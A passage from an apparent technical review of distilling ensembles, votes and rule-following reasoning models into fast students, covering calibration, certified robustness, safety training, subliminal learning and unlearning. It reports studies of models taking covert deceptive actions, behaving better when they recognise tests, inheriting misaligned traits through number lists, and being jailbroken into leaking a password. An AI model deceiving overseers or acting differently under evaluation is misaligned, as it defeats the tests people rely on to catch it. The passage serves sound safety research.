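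Lindqvist and colleagues also tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures damaged by noise, contrast changes and other corruptions. The student's confidence matched its accuracy about as well as the ensemble's did, but the student was slightly less accurate on undamaged pictures. The original training method converges poorly when there are many classes. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) first fits a Dirichlet distribution to the members' predictions, then trains the student to match that distribution instead. In language models, *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that such a student detects unfamiliar text well, but the result depends on the context.

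Some ensembles have little disagreement to preserve. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) notes that distilling the distribution of the members' predictions is useful only if the members are diverse and not overconfident. In Abbasi's *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), five networks learned to recognise 102 web services from encrypted internet traffic, and a student 112 times smaller than the ensemble learned from them. The members rarely disagreed, and by one standard score the student trained on the distribution of their predictions was the worst at detecting unknown services.

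By that score, the ensemble was no better at detecting unknown services than a small network trained without a teacher. A different detector, based on internal features, gave the ensemble a lead of 7.3 points. An ordinary student matched most of that lead, but a small network trained on slightly softened labels, without a teacher, matched more of it. The ensemble's detection also deteriorated faster over the 35 weeks of test traffic, and in two of three repetitions the student overtook it after about three months. Abbasi had registered the predictions before computing any test results, which makes the study a strong reason not to assume that an ensemble's uncertainty justifies its computation.

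### Ensembles of reward models

Disagreement is also useful for training language models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, and therefore towards any kind of answer the reward model overrates.

Several reward models together can catch some of these errors. If three of them score one answer 9, 9 and 2 and another answer 6, 6 and 6, the first answer has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Thomas Coste and collaborators found in 2023 that using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, greatly reduced this kind of exploitation.

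An ensemble cannot catch an error that all its members share. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and collaborators found that ensembles reduced reward model exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the members often made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

A student trained on the average score loses the warning given by disagreement among the ensemble's members. One could instead train it on the lowest score, which is also a single number, and it might match the ensemble closely on ordinary answers. But training a language model against the student pushes it toward answers that the student overrates, and no other member's score can offset the student's errors. A fair test would therefore train a language model against the student and score the resulting answers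 with the full ensemble.

### Majority votes and shared failures

Voting among independent models helps far more when failures are rare. If three such models each fail on 1% of inputs, the share on which the majority fails is

$$3\times 0.01^2\times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

If three models each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about 0.03%, about 34 times less often than a single model. If the models share half their failures, so that all three fail together on 0.5% of inputs, the vote fails on about 0.51%, which is only a twofold improvement. Adding more voters would not bring the failure rate below 0.5%.

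Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured this effect with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. A customer service chatbot held a password, and one prompt got it to reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 responses. Six copies of a checker model then voted on each response, and the system discarded it if at least four objected.

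A single checker approved 18.4% of the bad responses and 95.3% of the good ones. If all bad responses were equally likely to fool a checker, 2.2% of the approved responses would be bad. Some bad responses fooled checkers more often than others, and taking this into account raised the prediction to 4.2%. In the experiment, 32 of 1,000 approved responses (3.2%) were bad, but the sample is too small to show which prediction is more accurate.

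The two assumptions lead to very different prices at low failure rates. Each tenfold reduction in failures adds 3.5 times the price of an unchecked response under the first assumption and 13.4 times under the second. Watts and Sokol extrapolate both to one failure in a trillion, but 11 bad responses are far too few to support that extrapolation. If one bad response in a thousand got past every checker, about 0.03% of approved responses would be bad however many checkers voted.

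A student trained on the votes adds its own errors. Suppose each input has one right answer, a single member is wrong on about 1% of inputs, the vote is wrong on 0.03%, and the student disagrees with the vote on 2%. The student can correct the vote on at most 0.03% of inputs, so it is wrong on at least 1.97%, almost twice as often as a single member. To improve on a single member, it has to match the vote on about 99% of inputs. The best student that Stanton and colleagues distilled from five networks matched its ensemble on 86%. Their task was harder and their ensemble made more errors, so some of the student's disagreements may have been corrections, but a more reliable vote leaves fewer errors to correct.

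### Voting on open-ended answers

Amplification divides a hard question among many copies of a model. This makes errors more frequent because a mistake by any copy can spoil the answer. In 2016, Christiano proposed countering this with a separate step called reliability amplification.

Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for any number of proposals, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy has a 1% chance of acting against the others, two or more do so only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one does so 2.9% of the time, so if the system simply picked one of the three proposals at random, the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. The vote lowers this rate if the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals, or good proposals in general, better than chance.

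How much better they have to be depends on the next step. The failure rate at the start is 1%. If the good copies always win the vote, the rate falls to 0.03%, and a task with ten parts then fails 0.3% of the time, so the round makes the system more reliable. If the bad proposal still wins a tenth of the time, the failure rate is about 0.3% after the vote and 3% after the ten-part task, which is worse than at the start.

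Voting is harder when answers are open-ended, because good copies may all answer differently. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If the copies cannot agree on which answers are good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%, so they have to discuss the options and reach a consensus.

A series of decisions is even harder. Three copies may start with three different plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the system to a plan that only that copy understands. If that copy fails later, the others cannot continue the plan. Christiano says the copies must write down a shared plan that any of them could continue, but he left open how well this would work.

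The scheme also assumes that the copies have similar abilities, since one very capable bad copy could persuade two weaker good ones. The discussion takes time that each copy could have spent on the question. The 1% failure rate also has to hold for each question separately. If the copies fail 60% of the time on a particular question, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time. Distilling the result into a new fast model limits how low the failure rate can go. If distillation introduces failures on 0.5% of questions, the next round starts from at least about that rate.

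### Abstaining when models do not overlap

Consensus sampling handles open-ended answers without a discussion. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes it for harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The method uses a generative model's ability to compute how likely it was to produce any given answer.

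The operator has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer $y$ from it and computes the probability that every model assigns to $y$. It accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

and abstains if it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds. With three models, two of them assumed safe, an answer to which all three assign the same probability always passes. If one model assigns an answer a probability of 0.5 and the others assign it one in a million, the answer passes about six times in a million.

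Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe answers, the chance of returning one is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. The proof needs no definition of "unsafe". If the safe models produce a particular hidden flaw once in a billion answers, ten rounds ($R = 10$) raise the limit to once in a hundred million. The guarantee means little when safe models fail often. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) notes that attackers can get past current models' safeguards perhaps 5% of the time. At that rate, the limit after ten rounds is 50%, which is too high to offer protection.

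The algorithm is limited by how much the safe models overlap, meaning how much probability they place on the same answers. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, where $R$ is the number of rounds. This bound is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but fifty rounds also allow five times the risk of ten. For long texts, the overlap between independently trained language models may shrink exponentially with length, and the algorithm would then almost always abstain. It is more promising for yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

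In a small experiment, one of three image sources hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture over 30 prompts, which only shows that the rate is probably below 12%. The method abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the method would abstain more often with separately trained models.

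*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to abstain less. In one version, after $R$ rejections, the method flips a coin to choose between abstaining and returning one of the rejected candidates. Kalai and colleagues' bound does not cover those extra answers. With one round and one malicious model among three, the malicious model's answer would be returned about one time in six.

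This guarantee does not carry over to a student, because the proof depends on comparing the models' probabilities for each answer before releasing it. A student trained on accepted answers would generate its own answers without that comparison, and nothing would make it abstain.

### A certificate that belongs to the vote

In randomised smoothing, the voters are not different models but one network looking at many noisy copies of the same input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the network picks most often. If it picks that class with probability $p_A$, above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

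$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

This radius limits the overall size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value is on a scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to 5/255 per value, but not every change of up to 8/255.

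The proof considers the worst network that is consistent with $p_A$. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the network that loses the most votes from this is one with a flat boundary between classes at right angles to the shift. Even for that network, the top class keeps a share of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the share from 99% to about 91% at worst, and the share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches a size of 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier to handle. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 67%.

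Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the certificate uses a statistical lower bound from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the radius certified with 99.9% confidence at this noise level is at most 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000, and 1.91 with 100,000. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) gives 10,000 to 100,000 as the usual range and proposes a way to use far fewer.

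A student that predicts the outcome of the vote in one pass could save this computation. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trained a network to predict the vote counts. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's vote stays the same if an attacker changes the picture within the radius, but it doesn't cover the student, whose answer may change.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) recover part of the certificate. Their student predicts the vote shares, and they use a separate set of images to measure how much it tends to overestimate the top share. They then subtract a correction from every prediction before computing the radius. If the student predicts 0.99 and the correction is 0.03, the radius falls from 1.16 to 0.88. A positive radius then means, with a stated probability, that the student's answer matches the vote on that image and that the vote stays the same within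 the radius. The share of images certified was within 0.84 points of the share certified by sampling, with one pass instead of up to 10,000. After about 100,000 queries, the computation saved made up for the computation used in setup.

The stated probability applies to pictures drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, which an attacker's picture is not. If someone alters a picture before it reaches the student, the student may predict the vote incorrectly with high confidence and still report a positive radius. Park and colleagues' certificate is therefore useful for estimating how stable the slow classifier is on ordinary inputs, but it does not make the student robust.

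### Ensembles inside the vote

An ensemble can also serve as the network inside randomised smoothing. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the logits of several networks for every noisy copy. Noise pushes each network's margin up or down, and averaging cancels part of this. If ζ is the correlation between members, averaging $k$ of them multiplies the variance of the margin by

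$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 55% of its original value. The ensemble then assigns more of the noisy copies to the correct class, which raises $p_A$ and increases the radius.

On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648. With a better training method, the improvement was smaller, from 0.708 to 0.756. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network can't replace the ensemble, because it only estimates the same $p_A$ more precisely. In Horváth and colleagues' model of one example picture, an ensemble of 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network increased it by 28%.

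Running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture takes a million passes, so it is useful to distil the ensemble into a student. The theorem still applies if the developer smooths the student too and computes a new certificate from the student's own votes. That guarantee is as valid as any other, though its radius may be smaller.

*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi et al., 2022) introduces Certified Robustness Transfer, which trains a student to match its teacher on noisy images and can preserve the teacher's certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a teacher with an average radius of 0.550 produced students with 0.554 to 0.564. On ImageNet, a small teacher and its larger student both had 0.684, but the same student network reached 0.820 when trained directly with the teacher's slower method. The teachers were single networks, so these results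 do not show how much of an ensemble's larger radius a student would keep. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) offers a compromise between an ensemble and a single network by using one network with several output heads.

Horváth and colleagues also reduced how much of the ensemble has to run. For each noisy copy, the first few networks run, and the rest run only if the first few predictions differ. With ten networks, running two first made certification 3.25 times faster and gave an average radius of 0.576, compared with 0.583 for the full ensemble and 0.546 for one network. The certificate remains valid because the vote treats the whole procedure, including the stopping rule, as a single network.

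### When to distil, keep or combine

Replacing the ensemble with a student makes sense if all of these conditions hold:

- The operator uses only the ensemble's answers, not its disagreement or a certificate that depends on its vote.
- On new inputs like those in deployment, the student's measured failure rate is acceptable and lower than a single member's.
- Nobody has a strong incentive to search for the student's errors, or the student has passed its own attacks or has its own certificate.
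- There are enough queries to repay the computation spent on distillation.

The ensemble should be kept if the safety argument depends on the vote on each input, as in consensus sampling, or if the vote fails less often than any student can. It should also be kept if a rare failure would do great harm and there are few queries. The operator should first check that the members fail on different inputs, since otherwise a single member may do almost as well.

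Running the student with the ensemble as a fallback suits a busy service in which most inputs are easy and some answers can wait. The student answers when its uncertainty is low and sends everything else to the ensemble. If it sends 5% of queries to an ensemble of ten networks its own size, the average query takes 1.5 forward passes instead of ten. This only works if the student is uncertain about the inputs it gets wrong. If it gets 1% of inputs wrong and sends four-fifths of those to the ensemble, 0.2% of all answers are still student errors that never reach the ensemble.

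For that reason, the operator should choose the uncertainty threshold on unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones, and a student trained to match the distribution of the ensemble's predictions is a better choice here than one trained to match their average. Sending the ensemble a random sample of the queries that the student answered confidently also helps. If 10,000 such checks find no disagreement, the operator can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.03% of these queries. An attacker can still look for inputs on which the student is confident and wrong, so where attacks are likely, the decision to skip the ensemble needs its own certificate.

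## Slow trusted processes distilled into fast language models

Nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a language model, so there is no radius or tolerance to certify. But developers have slow processes they trust more than a single quick answer. They can split a question among several model calls, or have a model read written rules and reason about them at length. They then train a faster model on the results and test it.

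### Learning from a team of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the amplify-and-distil loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model receives a permutation (a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another) and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. In another, it must find the distance between two points in a network.

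A hand-written program $H$, standing in for a human expert, breaks each question into easier ones. To apply a permutation 12 times, for example, it asks where the item is after six applications, then where that result goes after six more. The current model $X$ answers both subquestions. Four processes ran side by side:

- $H$ and copies of $X$ answered sample questions together, and the researchers recorded each decision that $H$ made.
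- A second network learned to imitate those decisions.
- That network took the place of $H$ and, with copies of $X$, answered many more questions.
- $X$ learned to give the team's final answers directly, without subquestions.

At first $X$ answered at random, so the team could solve only questions that needed no help. Once $X$ had learned to answer those, the team could solve slightly harder ones, and so on. $H$ could look up single facts, such as one application of the permutation, but the training never used correct answers to the full questions.

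$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while the loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to $H$. A process too slow or expensive to label a whole training set can therefore still direct training.

$X$ was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than $X$ was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers to produce one. If $X$ gets 0.1% of questions wrong and errors are independent, doubling the number of applications five times raises the error rate to about 3%, even if distillation adds no errors.

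The puzzles have known answers, and a programmer could write down how to decompose them. The experiment shows the loop can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues say it gives no evidence about whether people can break down real questions this way.

### Deliberative alignment

In deliberative alignment, the slow process is a single model given a set of written rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this method to train its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer.

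OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training prompt, it puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The model writes out its reasoning, citing the rules, and then an answer. A second model, also given the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the resulting examples, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as part of the reward.

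The teacher is thus the student's own starting model with extra text in view. Researchers call this context distillation. If $s$ is the extra text, $x$ a prompt and $\theta_0$ the starting weights, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,s)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution over responses. Filtering changes the target for the better. Suppose the teacher breaks the rules in 5% of its responses, and the filter removes 90% of those and none of the others. About 0.5% of the remaining examples then break the rules, so a student that copies them well can be safer than its teacher.

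The student no longer has to read a long rulebook for every query. But it still reasons at length, so the method removes only part of the slow process.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also reports that o1 did better overall at avoiding harmful answers without refusing harmless requests. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

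OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a later experiment that compared the same models before and after training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote rules against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. After deliberative alignment on these rules, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. The tests covered more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training.

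In conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. OpenAI does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but one possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. Covert actions increased when researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and the training had made models more often aware that they were being tested.

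If a model behaves better on inputs it classifies as likely tests, a failure rate estimated from tests will understate how often it fails outside them. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

### Grading the student's own answers

Like the driving network that learned only from an expert, a language model trained only on its teacher's texts never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues developed on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher grades it (*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2023).

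The teacher does not write anything. It computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, and the penalty for token $y_t$ is

$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is about 3.9. If both give it 50%, there is no penalty. The average over the student's own texts is the KL divergence with the roles of teacher and student reversed, or reverse KL.

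*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example of this grading. A small student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead the student astray but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from the text before it. The correction therefore goes mainly to the step where the reasoning first went wrong, and a harmful conclusion may itself draw little penalty if the student's earlier text has made it likely.

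Grading takes far less computation than writing, because the teacher can process a finished text in a single pass. Thinking Machines cites these results for a Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's texts | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

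The method needs a teacher that can assign a probability to every token the student writes. A model with rules in its prompt can do that, but a team that splits up questions or a vote on finished answers doesn't directly produce these probabilities.

Reverse KL also makes the student's answers less varied and gives an unstable training signal where the teacher is uncertain, as Jin, Min and colleagues show in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of thinking, and that a teacher with higher scores may still give the student nothing new to learn.

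### Confidence without the evidence for it

A student model can learn to give better answers without learning how confident to be in them. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information. The table below covers the version where the teacher sees an expert demonstration, and compares each model's average stated confidence with the share of its answers that were correct.

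| Model and task | Stated, before | Correct, before | Stated, after | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% | 31.0% | 97.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, using software tools | 97.1% | 64.7% | 99.6% | 67.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1% | 33.8% | 88.2% | 45.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, using software tools | 91.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% | 67.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, stated confidence rose in every row after distillation, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed slightly or moderately. They write that distillation exacerbates overconfidence, but a fairer reading is that the models were already badly overconfident and distillation did little to fix it.

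The paper's explanation for the high confidence is convincing. A teacher that is given a good solution is justified in stating near-certainty, but the student learns to state the same confidence without being given the solution. The paper's remedy is to have the student attempt each training question several times and use its success rate as the target for its stated confidence. If three of eight attempts succeed, the target is 37.5%. With this change, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on the science questions was 38.2% and its accuracy was 50.0%, so it became underconfident. Olmo-3-7B was still overconfident by 17 points when using tools. Accuracy fell by less than half a point in one of the four cases and rose in the others.

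The training target has to come from outside the model's own claims. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-14B on its previously stated confidence barely brought its scores closer to an estimate based on its internal activations.

Deliberative alignment also gives the teacher information that the student lacks, but the problem should be milder there. The same rules apply to many queries, so the student can memorise them, unlike the solution to a question it has never seen.

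### Refusals in smaller students

OpenAI's student starts from the same model as its teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested the harder case, in which a reasoning model teaches a different and usually smaller model. They used seven teachers with up to 70 billion parameters and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion.

Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful answers, but their students were not reliably safer. A weak teacher more clearly reduced its student's general ability. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by roughly half.

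The students could reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single answer had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers produced internal activations closer to those of the student's original model than the safe answers did, so training had apparently added a safer way of responding without removing the old one.

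They used this to pick whichever of the eight answers was least similar to the original model. Attacks succeeded 28% to 35% less often on three benchmarks, but mathematics scores fell by 7.6% and general knowledge scores by 11.4%. The procedure also generates eight answers for every query, which loses much of the speed that distillation was meant to provide.

Other results suggest that the source of the training text matters as much as its content:

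- *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) distilled a teacher's refusals into Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, and jailbreaks then succeeded more often on all three. Training only on simple refusals made the Qwen and Llama models slightly safer than before, by 1.71% and 6.67%, but the models still became worse at mathematics.
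- *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety for a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model trained on Qwen3-8B's responses, with a notable loss of reasoning ability. Models trained on their own responses to prompts with an added instruction to refuse kept their reasoning ability. That is context distillation again.

The student also has to be trained on prompts that elicit the behavior it should learn. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), researchers removed layers from small language models, then retrained them with the original models as teachers. The originals had refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and removing layers lowered that to between 29% and 51%. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety prompts restored both behaviors, while a mixture without safety prompts produced a model that refused 50%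 of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

Models that handle direct harmful requests safely can be less reliable when the request is indirect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both responded safely to 100% of harmful requests stated directly in a long text, but were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments.

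*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, while GPT-OSS-20B's decision formed more gradually. This suggests that distilled reasoning may be fragile because the student copies the form of reasoning without learning its full function. This is only a hypothesis, since the two models differ in much more than whether they were trained by distillation.

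### Fast classifiers as students and judges

A safety classifier is in some ways easier to distill than an assistant. A slow model can read the rules, reason about an answer and decide whether to allow it, and a small network can learn to predict that decision. The network outputs a single number, so the ordinary distillation loss applies and fidelity is easy to measure.

A fast classifier's overall agreement with the slow judge is a poor measure of safety, because harmful answers are usually rare. If the slow judge would reject one answer in 1,000, a classifier that accepts everything agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Developers have to measure agreement separately on the answers that the slow judge rejects. They also have to attack the classifier, because Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifiers looked equally good on ordinary stories but differed in how long a successful attack took.

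Classifier errors are harder to notice when the same classifier selects the training data and grades the student. Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, for both tasks. Any kind of harmful answer that it misses could enter the training set and later pass the test. Simpler judges also make errors. The refusal detector in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, which looks for typical phrases, missed 12% of the refusals in a sample of 240 hand-labelled responses.

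### Traits hidden in numbers

A student may fail to inherit something good, but another danger is that it inherits something nobody can see in the training data. Alex Cloud and collaborators reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In the best-known experiment by Cloud and collaborators, the teacher is a language model with a system prompt saying that it loves owls. It continues sequences of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any output that is not a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tune the original model on the lists, without the system prompt. Asked for its favourite animal, this student names owls much more often than it did before fine-tuning. They also found that code could pass on such a preference, and that numbers and written reasoning could pass on misaligned behaviour.

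van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to public figures. A Qwen student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of responses. With lists from a teacher told to love Trump, the figure was about 78%.

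A simple statistical classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50. Yet training on such lists changed more than the stated preference. Qwen normally declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favourite politician, but declined less often after training on lists from the politician-loving teachers.

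The effect varied widely. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and Qwen's preference for a few animals fell after training on the number lists meant to increase it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight new tasks it tested, but when the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

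### Why the starting weights matter

Context distillation helps explain the result. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the owl experiment has the same objective as training on a rulebook, except that $s$ is text expressing a love of owls and the prompts have nothing to do with owls. The student can lower its loss by becoming more like a model with $s$ in its context.

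Cloud and collaborators also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. A simplified version uses a squared-error loss. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change, and let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step of size η moves the student's weights by

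$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, for any input. To a first approximation, if the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, training the student to match the teacher on numbers cannot reduce the student's preference for them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar one-step argument for a student that is not trained on its teacher's labels. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix of slopes, so the product can be positive or negative, and the student's step can point away from the teacher's change.

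The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps are not guaranteed to stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem also does not predict how strong a trait will be, so it is consistent with the uneven results across animals and models.

Most experiments suggest that a shared starting model matters, so using a different one lowers the risk of subliminal learning but doesn't eliminate it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no subliminal learning between models with different origins, but Hu and colleagues describe exceptions in which the prompts covered a broad range of topics or someone selected existing data to favour a trait. The evidence on rewriting is also mixed. Shuffling the numbers removes the effect, and *Subliminal Learning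 is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing removed it too, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which a trait survived faithful paraphrases.

### A fresh start leaves suppressed abilities behind

Unlearning is training that tries to remove an ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. It usually only suppresses the ability, which a little further training can bring back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) examined whether a student inherits the suppressed ability.

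Researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched their teacher almost perfectly, but when the researchers then trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean.

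The same thing happened when the teacher was a bilingual model whose Korean had merely been suppressed by one of three standard methods. Students that started from random weights relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The researchers found the same pattern with a model that could add and subtract but was supposed to forget how to multiply and divide.

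Starting from scratch requires a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. A larger α made the ability harder to recover but slowed the repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

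The results were weaker on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. Distillation made knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons harder to recover, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training did.

Teachers pass on a hidden trait in subliminal learning but fail to pass on a hidden ability in the unlearning experiments, and the students' starting weights explain most of this difference. The owl student shares its teacher's starting weights, so small differences in output push it towards the same internal change. The formerly bilingual student starts with the Korean ability in its weights, and training it to match its teacher's outputs never forces the removal of that ability. A student with random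 weights neither shares its teacher's starting weights nor already has the ability, so it learns mainly what the outputs show.

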